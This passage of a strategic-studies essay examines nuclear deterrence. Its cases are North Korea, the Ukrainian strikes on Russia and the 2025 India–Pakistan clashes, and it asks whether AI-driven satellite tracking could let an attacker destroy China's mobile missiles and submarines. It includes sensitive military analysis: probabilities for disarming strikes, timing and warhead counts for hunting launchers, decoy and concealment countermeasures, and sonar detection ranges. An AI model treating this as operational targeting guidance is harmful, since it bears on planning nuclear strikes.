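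North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul. American commanders told President Clinton that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. Perry recommended sanctions and reinforcements instead of a strike. In June, while officials were discussing how many troops to send, former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea would freeze its program. The freeze lasted until 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

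The question of preventive war arose again in 2017, when North Korea tested its first missiles able to reach the United States and its most powerful bomb so far. Estimates of its arsenal ranged from about a dozen weapons to 60. H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser, said publicly that preventive war was among the options the administration was preparing. Newspapers reported that officials were also considering a single limited strike to shock North Korea into talks, though the administration later denied having such a plan.

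The military obstacles had grown since 1994. The Pentagon's Joint Staff told members of Congress that only a ground invasion could find and destroy every part of North Korea's nuclear program with complete certainty. The Congressional Research Service estimated that between 30,000 and 300,000 people could die in the first days of fighting even if North Korea used only conventional weapons. The crisis ended in diplomacy, and Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018.

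In 1994, when North Korea had almost no nuclear weapons, the United States still held back from attacking it, chiefly because of its artillery. Nuclear weapons added to the expected damage from a war in 2017 and may have been decisive by then, but the earlier restraint makes the contrast with Iran weaker evidence than it seems that nuclear weapons keep a weak state safe.

### Why the comparison exaggerates the effect

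Iran and North Korea differ in much more than whether they have nuclear weapons. North Korea has had a defense treaty with China since 1961, and its artillery near Seoul can threaten an allied capital faster than anything in Iran's arsenal could. Iran also faced a hostile Israel with a strong air force, and had just lost much of its protection. Israeli strikes in 2024 had damaged Iran's air defenses and crippled Hezbollah, its main ally in Lebanon, and the friendly government in Syria fell that December.

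More generally, states that are hard to attack are more likely to succeed in building a bomb. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither country could do much in response. Comparing nuclear-armed states with states that tried and failed to build a bomb therefore partly means comparing states that are hard to attack with states that are easy to attack.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 20 states seek the bomb. Ten are hard targets, each with a 10 per cent chance of being attacked during the attempt, and ten are soft targets, each with a 60 per cent chance. An attack always ends the program. On average 7 of the 20 states suffer an attack, or 35 per cent, and 13 get the bomb, of which 9 are hard targets and 4 soft. Now suppose that nuclear weapons do not deter attacks, so each state faces the same chance of attack in the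 next period. On average 3.3 of the 13 would suffer an attack, or about 25 per cent. The attack rate would fall by more than a quarter even though the weapons had no effect.

Following one state over time avoids some of this difficulty. In 1971 Indian troops invaded East Pakistan, defeated the Pakistani army there in two weeks and made Bangladesh's independence possible. Since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, India has sent no army into Pakistan's heartland, despite several crises that gave it a motive. The comparison is imperfect, because India did not invade between 1971 and 1998 either, and Pakistan had a usable weapon for only part of that time.

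The attackers' own reasoning is also evidence that nuclear weapons deter. When Trump warned about an emboldened Iran, he assumed that a bomb would limit what the United States could do to the country. Nuclear weapons deter leaders who believe this, whether or not the historical correlation is reliable. But the same belief gives them a reason to attack before the bomb exists, so a nuclear program can provoke an attack that a finished arsenal would have prevented.

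### Ukraine's attacks on Russia

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and within weeks Ukraine claimed to hold almost 1,300 square kilometers. It was the largest ground attack on Russian territory since the Second World War. Ukraine wanted to draw Russian troops away from other fronts and to have land to trade in negotiations. Russia took about seven months to retake most of the area, with help from North Korean soldiers.

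Russia's published nuclear doctrine at the time, from June 2020, allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only when the attack endangered the existence of the state. The loss of a border district, less than 0.01 per cent of Russia's land, fell far short of that threshold. In November 2024, while Ukrainian troops were still in Kursk, President Putin approved a looser doctrine, which allows nuclear use against a conventional attack that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. Russia did not use nuclear weapons under the new doctrine, and its army kept pushing the Ukrainians out by conventional means.

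Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025 affected Russia's nuclear forces more directly. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia inside wooden cabins on trucks and launched them near air bases as far away as Siberia. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. The aircraft hit included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and which Russia no longer builds.

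Both versions of the Russian doctrine allow nuclear use after an attack on critical sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The raid did not plausibly meet that condition. Independent analysts estimated that about 200 of Russia's roughly 1,700 deployed long-range warheads were for its bombers. Even if Ukraine had destroyed every bomber, around 1,500 warheads on land-based missiles and submarines would have remained. Ukraine also had a conventional reason for the raid, since Russia was using these aircraft to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

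Putin told Trump by telephone three days later that he would have to respond. On 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine. Russia had launched attacks nearly as large the month before, so Ukraine's raid may have changed little. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that the aircraft had been damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would repair them. If Russia had seen an attack on its deterrent as grounds for using nuclear weapons, it would have had little reason to play down the damage.

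But Ukraine had been fighting off a full invasion since February 2022, so Russia had fewer conventional ways left to punish it. A state at peace considering the same raid would have more to lose. Russian nuclear weapons do, however, seem to have restrained Ukraine's allies, who could choose whether to join the war. NATO governments sent no combat troops, and for more than two years the United States limited how far into Russia Ukraine could fire American missiles. The war supports the claim that great powers avoid fighting a nuclear-armed state directly, but it also shows that a country already under attack may strike one.

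### India, Pakistan and the stability–instability paradox

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites it described as terrorist camps, some of them in Pakistan's Punjab province. It said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities and did not want escalation. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, though the two sides dispute how many, and both then launched drones and missiles.

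By 10 May India was hitting Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan struck back at Indian bases, and a ceasefire followed the same day. Each country had about 170 or 180 nuclear warheads.

Such fighting fits the stability–instability paradox, whose logic the American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. On the scale from the earlier table, the whole disputed stake is worth 10 and nuclear devastation is a loss of 100. Suppose a nuclear reply would completely undo an attack but might lead to general nuclear war. If the defender would lose 0.2 in the attack, replying is worthwhile only if the chance of general war is below 0.2 per cent. If the defender would lose the entire stake, replying is worthwhile up to a chance of 10 per cent. A nuclear threat can therefore be credible against conquest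 but not against a raid, even with the same arsenal.

Jervis's objection that small wars can get out of control applies to the attacker's calculation. If a raid has one chance in a thousand of ending in general nuclear war, that danger lowers the raid's value to the attacker by 0.1 on the same scale. A raid that would otherwise gain the attacker 0.3 is still attractive, but many raids with smaller gains are not. India's announcement on 7 May seems to have been an attempt to reduce this danger, while its strike near Nur Khan suggests it was willing to accept more of it.

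The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argues that the paradox misdescribes South Asia. Pakistan is the weaker conventional power and wants to change the status quo in Kashmir. If small wars there were certain to stay non-nuclear, India could answer a militant attack with its whole army, and Pakistan would have good reason not to provoke it. In Kapur's account, the danger of escalation shields Pakistani-backed attacks by deterring a full Indian response and drawing in outside mediators. This fits Pakistan's behavior better than Snyder's version does, but it fits India's behavior less well, since India has struck deeper in successive crises. In 1999 it kept its aircraft on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir, in 2019 it bombed one site in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it attacked nine sites and then air bases.

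Khalid Kidwai, the general who then managed Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, told Italian researchers in the early 2000s that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilized it politically. In 2025 India sent no ground troops across the border and damaged only part of Pakistan's air force, so it stayed below all of these limits.

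The paradox applies only between two nuclear-armed states, so it does not explain why Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Ukraine could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but Russia had other reasons for restraint, including American warnings of severe consequences, China's public opposition to nuclear use and the small military value of a nuclear strike on dispersed troops. The paradox also does not explain Iran's ballistic missile attacks on Israel in 2024, 2025 and 2026, since Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons but Iran does not. States without nuclear weapons can attack states with them if they expect to do too little damage to justify a nuclear reply.

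### Three thresholds

Nuclear weapons have failed to prevent limited attacks on ordinary targets. Within about two years, Iran fired missiles at Israel, India carried out air strikes on Pakistan, and Ukraine launched an offensive into Russia's Kursk region. Earlier, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on the Ussuri in 1969, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. None of the states attacked responded with nuclear weapons. The record does not support the expectation that a nuclear arsenal will stop such attacks, although it may still limit their size.

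The evidence suggests that nuclear weapons deter conquest and overthrow. No state has invaded the homeland of a nuclear-armed rival in order to occupy most of it or replace its government. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when Israel probably had a few nuclear weapons, but they mainly planned to recover land it had taken in 1967. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and set out to topple Iran's government in 2026, and neither country had nuclear weapons. Most nuclear-armed states also have strong armies or powerful allies, so nuclear weapons are not the only reason they have avoided such invasions. Pakistan and North Korea are more informative cases because each faces a stronger opponent with a serious motive to attack.

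The evidence is weakest on whether damage to nuclear forces would trigger a nuclear response. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and Ukraine later destroyed bombers that belong to Russia's deterrent. India bombed a base beside a nuclear headquarters. These attacks show that damage to nuclear forces does not always bring a nuclear response. But they left almost all of the target's weapons usable, and the attackers had conventional reasons that the other side could recognize. Russia could absorb the loss of ten bombers because it still had its missiles and submarines. Nobody has tried to destroy a nuclear state's whole retaliatory force, or enough of it to leave the state unsure that it could strike back.

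## China's land-based missiles and AI tracking of mobile launchers

An attacker trying to disarm China today would face a far larger force than the few missiles that worried Soviet planners in 1969. Most Chinese warheads are meant for land-based missiles. Some of these missiles sit in silos, which anyone can find in satellite images, and others ride on trucks that can leave their bases and hide. The argument that AI could break China's deterrent is largely about the trucks, because being hard to find has protected them. Even a strike that destroyed every land-based missile would leave China's missile submarines.

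### The force an attacker would have to destroy

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026) uses satellite images and official statements to estimate that it had about 620 by mid-2026. In its latest report, from December 2025, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. Reaching 1,000 by the end of 2030 would take about 76 new warheads a year, whereas China added only about 20 in 2025, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate cited in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

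The breakdown of the land-based force below comes from Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

| Missile | Basing | Launchers | Warheads assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-5 (three versions) | Older type of silo, liquid fuel | 23 | 71 |
| DF-31B | New silos, solid fuel | 320 | 150 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG | Trucks | 104 | 104 |
| DF-41 | Trucks | 28 | 84 |
| DF-26 | Trucks, range 4,000 km | 300 | 100 |

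The first four rows list intercontinental missiles, 132 of them on trucks. The DF-26 can reach Guam but not the American mainland, and probably only a third of its launchers have a nuclear role. An attacker could not easily tell which third, since some analysts think crews can swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one in the field.

The 320 new silos stand about three kilometers apart in three desert fields, and many are probably empty. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of them, but Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of loading on that scale. Either China moved about 100 large missiles into closely watched silos without it showing up in commercial satellite images, or the Pentagon is wrong. Both possibilities cast doubt on the idea that satellite images can settle where the missiles are.

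China also keeps its force at low readiness. Nearly all its warheads are in storage, some at regional sites and the rest in a hardened complex in the Qinling mountains, and perhaps 34 are on launchers at any time. The United States and Russia each have about 1,800 on missiles or at bomber bases. China's readiness may be rising. It probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and its missile force practices launching before enemy warheads land. In a 2021 exercise, a commander who learned that a strike would hit his battalion in five minutes ordered his crews to fire from where they were instead of evacuating.

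Fear of a disarming strike seems to be the main reason for the build-up. Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, dates the decision on its scale to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16, after Beijing had come to see the United States as its chief adversary. Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that American capabilities might push China either to build a larger force or to adopt a riskier strategy, such as launching on warning. China has since built a larger force and is preparing the means to launch on warning.

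### The case that a disarming strike is possible

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known argument that nuclear arsenals are more vulnerable to attack than most scholars assume. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they modeled a surprise American attack on Russia, which then had a far larger force than China has now. They assumed that Russia would be at its peacetime level of alert and would not launch on warning. They found that the United States could probably destroy all of Russia's long-range weapons, and the result held when they varied the accuracy and reliability of the American missiles. China's force looked even more vulnerable. In a Foreign Affairs article that year, they counted 18 Chinese missiles that could reach the United States, all in fixed positions, unfuelled and without their warheads.

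Their later article, *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), explains why they expected the danger to grow. A state can protect its weapons by hardening or hiding them, but Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy was defeating hardening and better sensors were defeating concealment. By their calculation, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance in 2017. Accuracy also allows smaller warheads, which cause less fallout and so might make a leader more willing to consider an attack. Their main example for concealment was North Korea, a small country with few roads, where radar satellites and aircraft could watch most of the places a launcher might drive.

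China's new silos weaken the argument that accurate warheads have made silo-based missiles vulnerable. If one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two independent shots have a 96 per cent chance and three have a 99.2 per cent chance. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are loaded has to aim at all 343. Three warheads for each would take 1,029, more than half of the warheads the United States has deployed. Even then, if 123 silos held missiles (the 23 older ones and 100 of the new), the chance of destroying every missile would be only about 37 per cent. With two warheads for each silo, it would be less than 1 per cent.

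In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist on nuclear strategy, built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate what China could have fired back after a Soviet first strike in 1984 and after American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. Models of this kind start with the whole force and subtract the weapons that the attacker finds and hits, those that malfunction, and those that defenses shoot down. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate had been, and remained, "far from assured," a conclusion that Lieber and Press might have accepted.

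Wu (2019) did not conclude that deterrence had failed. The United States and the Soviet Union sized their forces so that large numbers of warheads would be sure to survive, while China settled for much less. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls the Chinese approach "first strike uncertainty", which means keeping the other side from being confident that it could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons. He adds that this uncertainty has to be high enough to deter. Wu (2019) explained the weak results partly by China's own choices, because its leaders trusted the taboo on nuclear use and put political control of the weapons ahead of their survival. Given China's economic and technical capacity, he thought it highly unlikely that American improvements could push its deterrent below its 2010 level.

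That forecast has held up so far, at least on numbers. But the model's three dates all fall before the new silos and the current wave of AI, so it can serve only as a baseline. Kristensen and colleagues are much more confident than Wu. They write that no attacker, however large its arsenal, could prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because it can disperse launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas. This is their judgment, not a modeled result. They disagree with Wu less than it seems, because Kristensen and colleagues have in mind a China that has had time to disperse, while Wu's standard was whether retaliation is assured.

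### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Even with a 90 per cent chance of sinking each boat, an attacker was unlikely to sink all ten Soviet submarines, and a larger arsenal is even harder to destroy completely. If the defender has 100 weapons and the attacker destroys each one independently with the same probability, the chance that none survives is that probability raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
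|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

If an attacker had a 95, 99 or 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of China's 132 truck-mounted intercontinental missiles, and each outcome were independent, its chance of destroying all of them would be about 0.1, 27 or 88 per cent. Some surviving missiles might fail to launch or to get past American defenses, so the chance of retaliation is lower than these figures imply. But in the earlier model, a declining state that trusted its own deterrent and feared a loss of 100 needed to be 99.6 per cent sure of success before it attacked. To be that sure against 100 weapons, it would need about a 99.996 per cent chance of destroying each one, or one failure in 25,000.

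The calculation assumes that each launcher's chance of being destroyed is independent of the others', which is as doubtful for mobile launchers today as it was for China's few missiles in 1969. If a new sensor can detect one launcher through its camouflage, it can probably detect the others that use the same camouflage. If China has learned to fool the sensor, every launcher may be safe. In the extreme case, the attacker's method has a 95 per cent chance of finding every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, and five still survive on average, but the chance of destroying them all rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent.

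A less extreme case gives a similar answer. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the method works and destroys each launcher with probability 0.999, and a 10 per cent chance that China has found a countermeasure that lowers the probability to 0.5. The average is again about 0.95, and the chance of destroying every launcher is about 81 per cent. A table like the one above can therefore badly understate the danger to a force that depends on a single way of hiding.

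Correlation also creates a risk for the attacker, because if the method fails, dozens of missiles survive rather than five. The attacker cannot be more confident in the whole plan than in the method, which he can test against his own trucks but never against Chinese launchers under attack. No test could support a general's claim that an untried system was 99.6 per cent certain to work. This is a better reason to expect restraint than the table, because it holds even if AI makes the sensors extremely good. It is also why silos, trucks and submarines protect one another, since each needs a different method of attack and the attacker has to be sure of all of them.

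### Finding one launcher

To destroy a launcher that has left its base, an attacker must search the area where it might be, identify it among other vehicles, track it until a weapon arrives, strike it, and confirm the result in time to shoot again. AI would help much more with some of these steps than with others.

Searching for mobile launchers depends mostly on how often a sensor passes overhead. Radar satellites are the obvious tool because they work at night and through cloud. If one satellite can view a given place twice a day, 24 of them would give an average gap of 30 minutes between views, 144 would give 5 minutes, and 720 would give 1 minute. Software can direct the satellites and extract information from poorer images, but it cannot provide images when no satellite is overhead. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028.

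AI can help most with identification, since no team of analysts could examine frequent radar images of a country the size of China. But even small error rates matter at this step. Suppose software checks a million large vehicles, recognizes all 132 launchers and wrongly flags one ordinary truck in a thousand. It would flag about 1,000 ordinary trucks, so only 12 per cent of its alarms would be real. A second sensor with the same error rate, working independently, would cut the false alarms to about one. Combining data from many sensors could therefore make the list accurate enough for targeting, provided that the sensors don't misidentify the same vehicles.

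However, an attacker need not start with a million trucks. Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026* (2026) gives the coordinates of the bases and evidence that several mobile brigades have three or four separate launch units spread around the main garrison. Following each launcher from its gate would be far easier than searching the countryside for it. Chinese analysts seem to fear this kind of tracking. In November 2026 the New York Times reported on more than 100 recent Chinese studies, and World Journal's *紐時：美AI強權恐衝擊中核武戰略 解放軍核彈頭危險了* quotes Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, who says China worries that AI will let the United States quickly hit weapons as they emerge from hiding or start to move. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the Times investigation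 does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones.

Delay matters so much because the area an attacker must cover grows with the square of the time since he last saw the launcher. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of its last known position after 10 minutes and within 30 kilometers after half an hour. If one nuclear warhead wrecked launchers within 5 kilometers, the attacker would need at least 4 warheads to cover the smaller circle and at least 36 to cover the larger. Terrain and the road network would reduce these numbers by limiting where a heavy truck can go.

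Suppose that analysts take an hour to read an image, leaders take 20 minutes to decide and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher has had 110 minutes to move. Now suppose that AI reads the image in one minute and helps leaders decide in 90 seconds. (Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences have suggested, as a hypothetical, that American decisions could take 90 seconds instead of 15 to 30 minutes.) The delay falls to 32.5 minutes, almost all of it the missile's flight, and the area to search shrinks by a factor of about 11. It would still take at least 43 warheads to be sure of destroying one launcher.

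So the attacker needs weapons that arrive sooner or can change course on the way. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that missiles fired from submarines on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes. The delay in the example would then be 12.5 minutes, and the attacker would need at least 7 warheads. If satellites never lost sight of the launcher and could steer the warhead to it, one warhead might be enough. Steering requires hardware: a maneuverable warhead, a communication link that works during a nuclear attack, and enough satellites to watch more than a hundred launchers at once.

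Confirming whether a strike destroyed a launcher is also slow, because another satellite has to pass over the site, dust and fire obscure it, and a burnt-out decoy can look much like a burnt-out launcher.

### Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2025

The United States tried to hunt mobile missile launchers during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from its western and southern deserts. The coalition had almost complete control of the air and devoted well over 1,000 strikes to the Scud force. Its aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. The pilots had mostly hit decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers from the air.

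The survey also found that patrolling aircrews saw Scud launches on 42 occasions but identified a target well enough to attack on only eight. Iraqi crews could drive away within minutes of firing. The hunt probably helped, since Iraq fired fewer missiles after the first ten days or so, but the launches continued until the end of the war and totaled about 88.

Sensors have improved a great deal since then, and Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. Its military claimed to have destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers in 12 days. Israeli aircraft and drones flew freely over western Iran, attacked launchers as crews prepared to fire, and bombed tunnel entrances to trap others inside. The 1991 claims are a reason to treat Israel's own figure with caution. Iranian salvos did shrink as the war went on, which fits a real loss of launchers, although Iran may also have been saving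 missiles.

Even by Israel's figures, Iran still had about half of its launchers after nearly two weeks, and missiles it fired on the last morning killed four people in Beersheba. When Israel and the United States attacked in February 2026, Iran was able to fire at Israel and at American bases again. Israel could accept this result because conventional missiles that get through do painful but tolerable damage. A disarming strike on a nuclear power would have to finish in under an hour, without aircraft already overhead, a task that Israel had not completed in 12 days with aircraft overhead. The Iranian case is good evidence that modern sensors can make mobile missiles much less safe, but also that this falls far short of disarming a country.

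### Whether AI could make the hardware cheap

A state limited by its number of satellites and weapons could build more of them, and Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI could make this affordable. In his view, the requirements for a disarming strike have stayed out of reach because they cost too much, not because they are physically impossible. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military equipment expensive, and so cut its cost by a factor of ten for the state that leads in AI. The same radar satellites would then find launchers on land and help find submarines at sea, and thousands of cheap interceptors would shoot down the surviving missiles.

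Judging by his own figures, a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. He breaks down the spending of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent, and sales and administration another 21 or 22. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on manufacturing and launch. If AI made all the research, sales and administration free, costs would still be between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold cut would also require reducing manufacturing and launch costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths.

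Pimpale partly answers this by noting that production includes engineering work that AI could also do, and that the prices of bought-in parts include their makers' research costs. His example is a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its components may be worth a few thousand. Building hundreds of satellites instead of a handful would lower prices further, even without AI. His evidence makes a threefold or fourfold saving seem plausible, but a tenfold one would need AI to transform the whole supply chain. Factories, launch sites and test ranges would also take time to expand.

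*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, also makes the harder-to-answer point that China keeps its mobile launchers in their garrisons in peacetime, where they are as easy to target as silos. An attacker striking without warning would need to hunt only for launchers already out on exercise. Satellite tracking becomes critical only after China has raised its alert and dispersed the launchers.

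This point is stronger because China keeps some 586 warheads in storage and about 34 on launchers. An attacker who struck by surprise could try to bury the storage sites as well as hit the launchers, and a launcher that survived without a warhead could not retaliate until it received one. Kristensen and colleagues reply that a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension or conventional war, which would give China time to fit the warheads. Crises have usually gone that way, and China did raise its alert in October 1969. But Chinese leaders would have to give the order early enough. Xi has purged the missile force's commanders in a long anti-corruption campaign, and Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him less willing to give the force warheads in normal times.

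### Geist's argument about deception

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that more data and better AI will not necessarily expose hidden missiles. He says that combining data from many sensors into one reliable picture is computationally intractable when the other side is actively trying to deceive the sensors, and that more intelligent software would not change this. He also expects AI to help the side that is hiding plan more convincing deceptions.

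This kind of claim has a basis in mathematics. Suppose a satellite sees 100 similar trucks in one image and 100 in the next. A tracker has to match each truck in the second image to one in the first, and there are 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1 possible matchings, a number with 158 digits. Matching two images is still easy, because a well-known method finds the best matching without trying them all. But matching three or more images together is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method always finds the best answer in a reasonable time as the number of objects grows, and most mathematicians suspect that none exists.

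This result protects launchers less than it seems to, because it concerns the exact best answer in the worst case, and a tracker needs only a good answer in the cases that actually occur. Air traffic systems and military radars have used approximate methods for decades. Trucks stay on roads and cannot jump between them, which rules out nearly all the possible matchings. More frequent images also help, since a truck is easy to match if it moves 100 meters between images and the nearest similar truck is a kilometer away. An attacker who follows 132 launchers from known garrisons has a much smaller problem than one who tries to track every truck in China.

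A version of Geist's argument based on information rather than computing survives these objections. If a decoy gives off the same radar echo, heat and radio signals as a launcher and moves in the same way, no AI, however intelligent, can use those data to tell them apart. When a launcher and such a decoy enter a tunnel and both come out, a tracker has a one-in-two chance of following the right one. If ten launchers each do this once with a decoy, the chance of following all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024.

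Perfect decoys are difficult to build, however. A real launcher travels with escorts, communication vehicles and guards, and its crew acts as if it carries a nuclear missile. AI may be good at noticing that a supposed launcher never visits a maintenance site, or that its tires sink too little into soft ground. China would have to keep up the deception for years without a spy or an intercepted message giving it away. Long and Green's account of the Cold War shows that a defender can be wrongly confident that its missiles are hidden, since American intelligence followed Soviet mobile missiles better than outside experts believed.

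Geist's conclusion about certainty is therefore sounder than his argument from computation. AI might well let an attacker find most of China's launchers most of the time, but deception makes it very hard for the attacker to know that it has found them all, and five surviving launchers out of 100 are enough to destroy cities.

### Cheap countermeasures

Imperfect decoys are still useful if they use up warheads. Suppose China gave each of its 132 mobile intercontinental launchers four decoys that an attacker could not rule out in time. The attacker would face 660 targets and need 1,320 warheads to aim two at each. Aiming two at each of China's 343 silos would take another 686. The total of 2,006 is more than the United States now has deployed, and it doesn't include warheads for DF-26 launchers, submarine bases or command posts, or any held back to deter Russia. The United States could bring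 warheads out of storage, since its total stockpile is about 3,700, or use conventional weapons against the trucks. But China could then add four more decoys per launcher for far less than the extra weapons would cost the United States.

China can also make its missiles harder for an attacker to see. Launcher crews can move when few satellites are overhead, stay off the radio, park under bridges and in ordinary warehouses, and jam radar satellites from the ground. None of this requires advanced AI. Tunnels are more expensive but last for decades, and China already has many. To trap a launcher in a tunnel with several exits, an attacker would have to close all of them at once and keep them closed. In April and May 2024, more than 30 silos at Yumen, one of the new fields, sat under temporary covers, probably during repairs to faulty lids. Those covers were too low for crews to load missiles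 beneath them, but taller ones could hide whether a silo was being loaded.

Raising the alert level would be China's cheapest option but also its most dangerous. China could keep more launchers on patrol with warheads fitted, leaving fewer in their garrisons, and it could launch its silo missiles on warning, before a strike arrived. Both measures make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely, and China's leaders have avoided them for decades because they put control of the weapons first.

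An attacker with better AI would respond to each of these measures. Pimpale thinks the attacker would move faster, and that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could develop a workable disarming strike in two to five years. China began work on three silo fields in March 2020 and within about five years had dug 320 holes and, if the Pentagon is right, put missiles in about a third of them. A defender that can do that in the open, during a corruption scandal, has a fair chance of digging tunnels and building dummy trucks as quickly as its rival can launch satellites. It would have to start digging before the satellites were in orbit, because a tunnel entrance is easiest to find during construction.

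## Missile submarines and AI detection at sea

Strategists usually consider submarines the safest part of a nuclear force because seawater hides them. Sunlight fades within a few hundred meters of the surface and radar within centimeters, so satellites can photograph a truck on a road but not a submarine at depth. Sound travels much farther, but a modern submarine moving slowly makes very little noise. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other.

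A submarine in port is as easy to target as a silo. The protection a country gets from its submarines depends on how many are at sea, how quiet they are and where they patrol.

| | Missile submarines | Usually at sea | Noise | Patrol areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | Perhaps 8 to 10 | Probably the quietest | Open Atlantic and Pacific |
| Russia | About a dozen | Uncertain, probably few | Newest boats close to American levels | Barents and Kara Seas, Sea of Okhotsk |
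| China | 6 in service | One at most times, sometimes none | Early boats much louder | South China Sea, Yellow Sea, perhaps the Bohai |
| Britain | 4 | At least 1 | Very quiet | Open ocean, mainly the Atlantic |
| France | 4 | At least 1 | Very quiet | Open ocean, mainly the Atlantic |

British and French policy is to keep a missile submarine at sea at all times. The other figures for submarines at sea are outside estimates, because navies keep their patrol schedules secret.

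The United States relies on submarines more than Russia or China does. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that American submarines carry about 970 of the country's 1,770 deployed warheads. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that these boats can use tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean and need no escorts. Russian and Chinese ports lie close to American allies, whose sensors could detect submarines heading out to sea. Both countries therefore keep their boats near home, as the Soviet navy did. Cote (2019) argues that geography determines, at least to some degree, how countries fare undersea.

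Geography is a particular problem for China's missile submarines. Their newest missile, the JL-3, has a range of about 10,000 kilometers. It could reach the northwest of the continental United States from the Bohai, the shallow gulf east of Beijing, but no part of the continental United States from the South China Sea, where China bases the submarines. To hit Washington, D.C., a submarine would have to sail past northeastern Japan. Kristensen and colleagues found all six of China's missile submarines in port in satellite images from 8 March 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) reports a count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that includes a seventh and an eighth, launched by 2025, but a new submarine can take a year or more to enter service.

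Estimates of how much noise Chinese missile submarines make conflict. According to one, the earliest boats of the current class, the Type 094, make about 100 times as much noise as the quietest American and Russian ones. Chinese sources have claimed a noise level similar to that of older American attack submarines, the nuclear-powered boats that hunt other vessels. In 2018 a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them in a crisis.

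### What the sensors can detect

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to listen for a submarine's machinery and propeller. It makes no sound, so it is the main sensor for an attack submarine hunting in hostile waters. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated its range in the Miyako Strait, the main passage from the East China Sea to the Pacific. An array towed behind an American ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometers and a fast one at 3 to 49. A long array on the seabed would detect the slow one at 5 to 63 kilometers.

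Detection ranges vary this much because ocean conditions vary. Background noise in the deep South China Sea changes by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

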